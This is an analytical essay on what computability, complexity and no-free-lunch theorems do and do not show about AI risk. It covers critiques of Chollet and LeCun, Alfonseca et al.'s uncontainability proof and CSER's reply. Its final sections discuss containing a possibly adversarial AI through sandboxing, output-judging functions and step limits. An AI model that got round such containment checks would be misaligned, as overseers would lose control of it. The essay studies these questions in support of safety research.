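# How much weight in-principle possibility and impossibility arguments deserve in AI risk debates

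## How a theorem becomes a claim about AI risk

An in-principle argument claims that something can or cannot exist, based on logic, mathematics or physical law rather than evidence about actual systems. Such arguments are common in the debate over AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does serious and perhaps irreversible harm. For most of the debate's history, the systems in question did not exist, so nobody could measure them, and a theorem was often the strongest support anyone could offer for a claim.

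Claims of impossibility can reassure or alarm people about AI, and so can claims of possibility. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) offers reassurance by arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) gives cause for alarm by proving that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will harm people. Among possibility claims, John von Neumann's proof that a machine can build a copy of itself from a description underlies fears of replicators that spread out of control. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything an AI can, which would remove one reason to fear that machines will leave us behind.

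People use theorems from the theory of computation to justify both calm and panic about AI risk. The problem is in the inferences they draw from the theorems, which do not contradict one another.

### Theorem, bridge premise, conclusion

Each of these arguments draws a conclusion about the world from a theorem about idealised objects and a bridge premise, which is the extra claim needed to apply the theorem to actual AI systems. Most of the text tends to be about the theorem, with only a sentence on the bridge premise.

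Landgrebe and Smith's book against AGI gives two reasons for its conclusion: human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer. If both reasons are true, nobody can run a brain on a computer, but it doesn't yet follow that AGI is impossible. The condensed version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* starts with the missing bridge premise, that building AGI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence. This premise is not mathematical. A pocket calculator multiplies without emulating a brain, and anyone who thinks general intelligence is different needs to argue for the difference.

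Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that Landgrebe and Smith show in their book only that a perfect model of the brain is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could succeed.

Some bridge premises are good. No sensible investor funds a perpetual-motion machine, because conservation of energy has held for every engine anyone has measured, and a new arrangement of wheels and magnets gives no reason to expect an exception. An in-principle argument can settle a practical question when its assumptions fit the world that closely.

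### Kinds of possibility

The word "possible" covers at least four standards. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, which rules out an even prime number greater than two but not a perpetual-motion machine. Physical possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature, which rules out the perpetual-motion machine. Something is technically possible if somebody can actually build it, and economically possible if somebody can afford to and has a reason to. Making gold from other metals was physically possible in 1900, but nobody knew how. Physicists have since done it in particle accelerators, but in such tiny amounts and at such expense that it can't compete with mining.

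The philosopher Jerry Fodor had an answer to people who confuse these standards: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use the remark as an epigraph in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but deny that this means engineers can expect to build human-level AI.

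Fodor's remark applies to arguments that reassure people as much as to those that create hype or fear. *Complexity no Bar to AI* considers the argument that humans and AIs belong to the same computability class, so a human could think anything an AI could. It replies that an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, but no such ant has ever existed.

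Impossibility results also differ in strength. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) separates limits on deduction, which no amount of computing time removes, from intractability, where a solution exists but finding it would take more time or memory than anyone has.

### What computers cannot do, and what they cannot do quickly

Both sorts of limit start from the Turing machine, the model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, as long as the job needs, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. To add one to a binary number, the head starts at the rightmost digit and moves left, turning each 1 into a 0, until it meets a 0 or a blank. It writes a 1 there and stops, so 1011 becomes 1100. As far as anyone knows, Turing machines can compute everything that any computer can. Turing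 also showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other step by step after reading its description from the tape. A laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose some program H always gave the right answer. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. When D runs on its own text, it loops if H answers that it halts, and it halts if H answers that it loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can always give the right answer.

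A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that an algorithm can still give correct answers for some programs despite the halting result. For example, a program that prints one word and then ends clearly halts.

A problem can be proved undecidable by reduction, which means showing that solving it would also solve a problem already known to be undecidable. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P in a sealed space, where P cannot touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if P halts, so a perfect deletion-checker would also be a perfect halting-checker, which cannot exist. *Superintelligence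 cannot be contained* uses the same construction, with harm to humans in place of file deletion.

A decidable problem may still take too long to solve. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. For n = 60, a method that takes n² steps needs 3,600 of them. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a billion billion, or some 36 years at a billion steps a second. For n = 100, the first method needs 10,000 steps, while the second would take roughly 40 trillion years at the same speed.

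The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n. NP contains the problems where a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed route by adding up its distances. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

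PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP, because a machine can try candidate proofs one after another and reuse the same memory. It also includes questions like whether the player to move can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A single line of moves doesn't prove that the player can force a win, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every reply.

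These classes usually describe the worst case, the hardest input a method could be given, but the average case can take far fewer steps. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs about n² steps to sort a list of n items in the worst case, while merge sort never needs more than about n log n. Quicksort is still usually faster, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes.

### Five questions to put to a theorem

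A theorem's relevance to a real AI system depends partly on what the theorem quantifies over. Undecidability results show that no single checker works on every program. Some checker might still work on the program a company plans to run, particularly if engineers write that program to be easy to check. By contrast, a possibility theorem is usually true if even one machine has a given property, and that machine may look nothing like what anyone would build.

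If a theorem concerns the worst case, its weight depends partly on whether an adversary can choose the case. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, which is a worst-case result, yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports exact solutions for instances of up to 85,900 cities. The same essay mentions that an adversary who can choose Quicksort's input can force the slow case and use it to attack a system. An AI trying to get past a safety check would be this kind of adversary, and Brcic and Yampolskiy describe safety as a matter of worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary. Worst-case results therefore deserve more weight in an argument about containing a hostile AI than in one about whether an AI can plan a delivery route.

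A theorem that rules out exact answers may still allow approximations good enough for practical use. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, a difference too small to matter to a traveller. On safety, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive theorems rule out 100% guarantees but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. They rightly ask how strong a guarantee is enough, since a method that works 99.9% of the time is excellent for delivering parcels but might be terrible for preventing catastrophes.

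A theorem may depend on assumptions that are unproved or unrealistic. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the step from "NP-hard" to "no fast method exists" rests on a conjecture, though most experts believe it. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a conjecture of this sort when they describe NP-hardness as provable infeasibility. A proof that a problem is hard if some unproved conjecture is true establishes only conditional hardness. Other assumptions are idealisations that nobody expects to hold. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table of theorems lists one limit on controllers as proved under "perfect information and infinite speed", and the uncontrollability of AI as more or less proved "under degenerate conditions".

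The proves-too-much test checks whether an argument would also rule out something known to exist. Yampolskiy's own uncontrollability theorem does badly on this test. The survey acknowledges that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent under explicit control (control by orders that the agent takes literally), including humans, and even to a person's control over themselves. People do follow orders and exercise self-control, so the theorem must rule out something other than control in the ordinary sense.

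An argument by the technologist Nathan Myhrvold has a similar problem. He argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear running out of work, because some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* observes that chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, and computers beat the best human players at both. The test shows that one of the argument's premises must be false, but not which one.

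### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

An example from outside AI shows the gap between what a theorem proves and what happens in the world. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a flow that starts smooth could "blow up", reaching infinite speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-made proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

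In November, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved that blow-up can occur without an outside force. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

So the theorem is about as secure as a theorem can be. It would imply that water can reach infinite speed only if water obeyed the equations at every scale. That bridge premise is false, because the equations treat a fluid as a continuous medium and water consists of molecules. OpenAI correctly concluded in its announcement that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up marks a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* gives the example of a bathtub drain,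 where the equations may predict infinite spin at a single point but the real water cannot reach it.

Engineers have only ever treated the equations as an approximation, so Live Science is too gloomy when it adds that the trusted model would then be wrong and that nobody would know where it breaks. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, that the equations have "a certain regime of validity", and Justin Beroz, who runs a company that specialises in turbulence, summed up the effect on engineering as "not much". Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, assured readers that planes would not fall out of the sky. Tao (2026) wrote in a post on 3 September, before either proof appeared, that people who simulate fluids know from experience what their methods can and cannot do, and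 that a blow-up would not radically change how they model the weather.

The proof needs only one flow, so it doesn't show how typical flows behave, and Kovac calls the scenario contrived. Schaefer thinks the proof could still help identify the regimes in which the equations are incomplete.

Tao had earlier proposed a different route to blow-up, which Jason Rute described on the Lean community forum (2025). The idea was to build a self-copying machine, called a von Neumann machine, out of ideal fluid. Each machine would make a smaller copy and transfer all its energy to it, and so on without end. An ideal fluid always has room for a smaller copy, but in water the machines would soon need parts smaller than a molecule.

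## No-free-lunch theorems and the claim that general intelligence is impossible

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. The same is true of search methods. Several critics of AGI have cited the theorems as proof that no intelligence can be general.

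The learning theorem concerns supervised learning, in which a program sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to label the rest. A target function is the complete rule that gives every input its correct label. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states the result for any training data d and any two learning algorithms a₁ and a₂:

E(Φ | d, a₁) = E(Φ | d, a₂)

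E is the expectation when every possible target function is equally likely, and Φ is the error on inputs outside the training data. The theorem leaves out the training inputs because a program could get those right by memorising them.

In a search problem, a program tries inputs one after another, looking for one with a low cost. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible costs, so that the number of possible cost functions f is also finite. They prove that

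Σ P(c | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(c | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every f, and c is the list of costs an algorithm has found after trying m different inputs. Any score based on those costs therefore has the same average for both algorithms. A program that looks for low ground by walking downhill does no better, on this average, than one that looks for it by walking uphill.

### A case with eight functions

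Suppose there are three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. There are eight possible target functions: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. A learner is given the first two labels, 0 and 0, and has to predict the third. Only 000 and 001 fit the data. If all eight functions were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The same is true if the first two labels are 01, 10 or 11. A learner that predicts patterns will continue, a learner that predicts they will break and a learner that always predicts 1 all average 50% accuracy.

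The search theorem holds for the same eight functions. Suppose a program must find a 1 and may check two inputs. Four of the functions have a 1 at the first input it checks, whichever input that is. Of the other four, two have a 1 at the second input it checks. The program therefore succeeds on six of the eight functions, whatever order it uses.

Now suppose the functions are not equally likely. The constant functions, 000 and 111, have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have a probability of 1/12 each. After the learner has seen 0 and 0, the function 000 is three times as likely as 001, so guessing 0 is right 75% of the time. Only the weights have changed, so the earlier 50% result came from averaging uniformly over the functions.

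Uneven weights can also favour the learner that expects patterns to break. If 001 and 110 are the functions with a probability of 1/4 each, guessing 0 is usually wrong:

| Weights | Probability of 000 | Probability of 001 | Guessing 0 after 0, 0 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions equal | 1/8 | 1/8 | 50% |
| 000 and 111 favoured | 1/4 | 1/12 | 75% |
| 001 and 110 favoured | 1/12 | 1/4 | 25% |

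This is why Wolpert warns that it isn't enough to point out that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Someone who prefers one algorithm to another also needs a reason to think that the real distribution favours it.

### Why anyone would average this way

Wolpert and Macready wrote in their 1997 paper that it is "certainly true" that no class of problems a practitioner faces has a uniform distribution. They used the uniform case to isolate what makes an algorithm succeed. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all functions, of how well it does on each function times the probability of that function, so it does well if it is good at the functions that are likely to come up. Decades of research on finding shortest round trips have produced algorithms that do well on the maps people care about, in exchange for doing worse on maps that nobody will ever use.

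More surprisingly, Wolpert concludes that cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, performs only as well as anti-cross-validation under the uniform average. In both procedures, a researcher holds back part of the data and trains each candidate algorithm on the rest. Cross-validation picks the candidate that does best on the held-back data, while anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Anyone who prefers cross-validation is therefore assuming something about the world. Wolpert points out that this assumption is undisputed but that nobody has managed to state it formally.

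In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald object to the uniform average. They explain that a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, though it can look like a neutral way to express ignorance. Under this distribution, the next label is still a coin toss however many examples a learner has seen, so it is unsurprising that all learners are equal on average.

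Wolpert's reply is that the algorithms also perform equally well when we average over all possible distributions, not just over all functions, so the uniform distribution is typical rather than a special case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average weights all distributions equally, which also needs a justification. They conclude that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, and that seems right.

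The theorem does hold for some distributions that are not uniform over all functions. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when all functions in a finite set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's values among its inputs always gives a function that is also in the set. For example, a set containing a height map of the Alps would also have to contain every rearrangement of those heights, including ones with summits next to valley floors, and each would be as likely as the real map. Igel and Toussaint think real-world problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

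*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that the theorems hold for functions of real numbers only in a few extreme cases. This is a weaker objection because a digital computer stores every number with finitely many digits, so it always works with a finite set.

### Chollet's essay and its critics

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far exceed human intelligence. Chollet argued that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence, because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He held that all intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised for being human in the same way that an octopus's is for being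 an octopus.

The bridge premise is that a general intelligence would have to do well across all possible problems, weighted equally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed this premise in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the universe is highly ordered and that an AI only has to work here. Someone who thought every sequence of coin flips equally likely would still expect tails half the time after watching a coin land heads a thousand times, but nobody reasons that way, or should in our universe.

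Yudkowsky also argued that some predictors are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but not for other coins. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts its prediction to past flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, this rule does about as well on the 73% coin as the specialised rule, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can do more, such as noticing that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads for every flip. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an idealised method that considers every pattern a program could produce and gives more weight to those with short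 programs, though no real computer could run it.

Laplace's rule loses little accuracy by being this general. If the coin turns out to be fair, the rule's estimate soon settles near 50%, and its predictions are only slightly worse than those of someone who knew the coin was fair from the start. The theorem does show that a learner must lose somewhere, but most of the losses can fall on sequences with no pattern to find.

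Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* points out that a human brain is a physical system that learns, so a no-free-lunch theorem that ruled out machine intelligence would rule out human intelligence too. Chollet could answer that human intelligence isn't general either, but then the argument permits machines with the same "specialised" intelligence as ours, and more of it. An intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is good at designing AI, which is a single field of engineering.

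Arbital dismisses some no-free-lunch results, but it counts the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion, as one that does limit what we can do.

In *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, since it shows only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem, and described citing it to show the limits of AI as "not a promising sign". In Aaronson's view, Chollet's essay came nowhere near computer science's standard for showing that something is impossible. The halting-problem proof meets that standard by deriving a contradiction, but Chollet's essay derives none from the idea of an intelligence explosion. Aaronson found the certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts superhuman AI, just as unwarranted.

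Chollet later made better use of the idea of specialisation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. This definition allows one system to be more general than another and gives researchers something to measure.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialists

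Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived the dispute in December 2025. He said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because we can't hold enough positions in memory.

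Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains are still extremely general. His reasons included that brains are approximate Turing machines and that people who evolved to hunt and gather went on to invent chess, science and the 747.

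Despite the insults, the two agree that no finite system is good at everything and that humans can learn a great many things. They disagree about whether to call that ability "general".

A few weeks later, LeCun and three colleagues made the longer case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, since there are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of just ten binary features, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But nearly all of these functions are tables of arbitrary answers that nobody has any use for, so our failure to learn them is weak evidence about how general our intelligence is across other problems.

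Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out AGI defined as competence at literally everything, and that a system with a finite budget does better to concentrate it on a few tasks. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. The budget argument may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't involve budgets. Under the theorem's uniform average over all problems, every algorithm performs equally well, so the protein specialist does no better than the generalist. Whether one system loses much by learning both tasks depends on how much the tasks have in common, which only experiments can settle. Goldfeder and colleagues mention evidence that training on several tasks can help when they share structure and hurt when they compete.

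Superhuman adaptable intelligence, the concept proposed in place of AGI, should not reassure anyone who worries about AI risk. By definition, such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. Most people who fear AGI have something like this in mind.

### General relative to what?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) turns the point about specialisation into theorems. It defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a resource budget, and proves that no definition can omit the distribution. If an agent does well on one task and worse on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores, the agent qualifies as an AGI when all the probability is on the first task but not when it is all on the second. Another theorem shows that if we allow every distribution,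 an agent's guaranteed average score is its score on its worst task.

Both theorems are correct, but the same proofs would also apply to a good doctor or a seaworthy ship. No doctor is good for every possible mix of patients, since one mix consists entirely of people with the disease that doctor always misses. Medical competence is still a meaningful idea because we assume roughly the mix of patients that doctors see, and say more when it matters. Majumdar argues that "this system is an AGI" means nothing until someone states the tasks, but doesn't deny that AI systems are becoming more capable. A definition of AGI should therefore state the tasks, but the need to do so doesn't prevent anyone from building the machine.

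Majumdar goes too far in claiming that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can always stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. The proof adds tasks the system fails, and it works only if there are more of them than the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, a system that fails none of the original tasks still meets the breadth requirement after a change that affects 4% of them.

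Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the part of the no-free-lunch results that still holds without the uniform average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. In the eight-function case, a learner that predicts patterns will continue fails on 001, while one that predicts they will break succeeds. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it favor some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

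This raises David Hume's old problem of how we can justify learning from experience without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who think Hume's demand was too general. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean we all have the same mother. A doctor who predicts the course of an illness relies on assumptions about that illness, not on a general principle that nature is uniform.

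Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the same idea to machine learning. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. One common method picks the rule in the set that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theory can guarantee that, with enough data, this method does nearly as well as the best rule in the set. It gives no such guarantee for picking the rule with the most errors. The justification is relative to the model, because the method will probably find a good rule only if the set contains one. The no-free-lunch theorems don't bear on whether it does, which depends on the subject being studied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the regress doesn't go away entirely, because each local assumption needs support from further evidence, but this is normal in science.

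### Whether one bias can cover the dangerous tasks

Even if every learner needs a bias, an AI could be dangerous with a single bias that suits most of the tasks that matter. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a preference for simplicity works well across a wide range of tasks. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so a uniform average over all possible data is almost entirely an average over noise.

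Real data are usually far from random. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of datasets and used them to compress the labels. This worked well on most of the datasets and would have been nearly impossible if the labels had been random. They then tested whether a bias that suits one field carries over to another. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The pixels had no meaningful arrangement, so the assumptions about images built into the networks were useless. The networks still performed well, and a mathematical bound based on simplicity alone accounted for most of their performance.

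Language models have the same bias toward simplicity. When Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3 number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce simple, repetitive output, so part of the bias comes from the network's design rather than its training.

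They also tested the common belief that small datasets need small models and large datasets need large ones. They combined a small image network with a large one and penalized reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, while each network alone did well on only one kind. A single learner can thus be flexible and still prefer simple answers, without a person choosing the right model for each job.

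Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which biases to build into a model. That is slightly too strong, since the theorems give good reason to think a model needs some bias. But Goldblum and colleagues are right that the theorems don't show how wide a range of tasks one bias will cover. Their experiments don't fully show this either. Classifying rows of a table is very different from planning a cyberattack, and they note that transformers, the design behind most language models, use a fixed amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure.

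*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* sets the no-free-lunch theorems aside as uninteresting, because we only need an intelligence that works in almost all environments. It then raises the remaining doubt, that generalising might still be very hard. That could be true, but showing it would take a different argument, such as van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia theorem on the difficulty of learning to behave like a human.

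For AI risk, the relevant tasks include finding flaws in software, persuading people, managing money, running experiments and designing better AI. These tasks look very different, but they all involve the same physics, arithmetic and human beings. People learn all of them with one kind of brain, which evolved for none of them except perhaps persuasion. This shows that one inductive bias is enough to learn all these tasks to a human level, but not that it is enough to reach a much higher level.

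Even if specialists turned out to be better at each task, someone could combine them into larger systems, as Goldfeder and colleagues themselves suggest. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that it matters little whether we think of a system as one agent or a hundred if, from the outside, it pursues goals coherently.

The surviving theorem guarantees that every learner has blind spots, but it doesn't establish where they are. It would be reassuring only if someone also showed that an AI's blind spots include a task it needs in order to do serious harm, and that it couldn't get another system or a person to do that task.

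## Undecidability and the claim that AI cannot be proved safe

People cite theorems about programs that check other programs as proof that nobody can ever show an AI to be safe. Most of these theorems build on a result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on the output a program gives for each input, such as whether it outputs the word "fire" for at least one input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

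The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, as in the "fire" example, and choose some program Q that has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we write a new program that first runs M on w and then does what Q would do with the new program's own input. If M halts, the new program gives the same outputs as Q, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A perfect checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

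The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines or contains a particular instruction, which anyone can check. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies the theorem to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. That is too broad, because the number of rules in the machine's table is a non-trivial property and anyone can count them. The difference is useful because a strict rule about text can enforce a rule about behaviour. For example, if a language has no instruction for deleting files, no program in that language deletes files.

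### From halting to harm

Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues published the journal version of their containment theorem in January 2021. They imagine a function Harm(R, D), which determines whether a program R will harm humans given D, a description of the state of the world. They also assume an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and finishes in a finite time. The proof uses the same reduction that rules out a perfect deletion-checker, with harm in place of deletion. A program called HaltHarm first runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then runs HarmHumans(). Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. A program that computed Harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

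The proof is correct, but it applies to the set of all programs, not to any one superintelligence. To close this gap, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which states that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input includes everything such a machine can run, and that its language includes HarmHumans(). This assumption makes one machine as hard to check as all programs together, since the machine might run any of them.

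Assumption 2 combines the ability to run any program with the ability to do harm as a result, but engineers often separate the two. A web browser runs whatever code a website sends, but keeps that code away from the user's files. This protects the files even though nobody has a general method for telling whether a page's code would delete them if it could.

The definition of containment is also stricter than the paper's title suggests. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocks a harmless action, or that keeps the machine switched off, fails this definition, so the theorem rules out only containment with no false alarms.

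Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. They compare containment to checking source code, where programmers make progress by accepting approximate solutions, and write that in the best case we would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also point out that we run billions of programs without formal guarantees, and are confident for all practical purposes that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but they admit that computability theory can't settle the question.

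### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Programmers can also write code that is easier to verify, and they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

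Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs. They say a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would need a language that can express any computation. But using such a language doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. C can express any computation, and researchers have verified whole operating-system kernels written in it.

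A 2024 result weakens one of the paper's illustrations. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols before halting as any machine of its size can, and no algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. The paper uses them to suggest how hard containment would be in practice: even among machines with five states, about 40 seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved which five-state machines halt, and a computer checked the proof. The general problem remains undecidable, and some six-state machines lead to questions that resemble famous unsolved problems. But the theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular machine will be easy or hard to analyze.

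CSER is right about the logic, but its reply is only partly reassuring. AI agents now routinely write and run their own code, so developers are not avoiding arbitrary subroutines. The particular program that matters is also an enormous neural network that nobody designed to be checkable. CSER accepts that such systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

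Newer papers still rely on the broad reading. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the undecidability of harm as one reason to think general guarantees are infeasible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful models will be unpredictable. But apart from its limited memory, a laptop has the computational power those arguments require, and we routinely predict what it will do.

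### Building an AI from checked parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal version of CSER's suggestion that engineers could design for checkability. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, they propose starting from a finite set of components and operations already proved safe, and building only systems that combine them in ways that preserve the proof. This method yields infinitely many provably safe systems, even though no algorithm can sort all systems into safe and unsafe.

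Melo and colleagues also require that the AI always halts. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it halts. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, but in practice there are too many. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. They therefore suggest adding a judge function that inspects each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The resulting system is safe by construction if someone can write the judge function.

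Agents are the weak point because they run the model in a loop. Even if each step halts, the loop may run forever, and a judge that examines one output at a time doesn't examine the outputs' combined effect. One proposed remedy is to limit the number of steps. Another is to give the system a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The penalty works only if the system maximises reward minus penalty, which is the sort of claim a verifier would need to prove. A step counter outside the model works regardless of what the system maximises.

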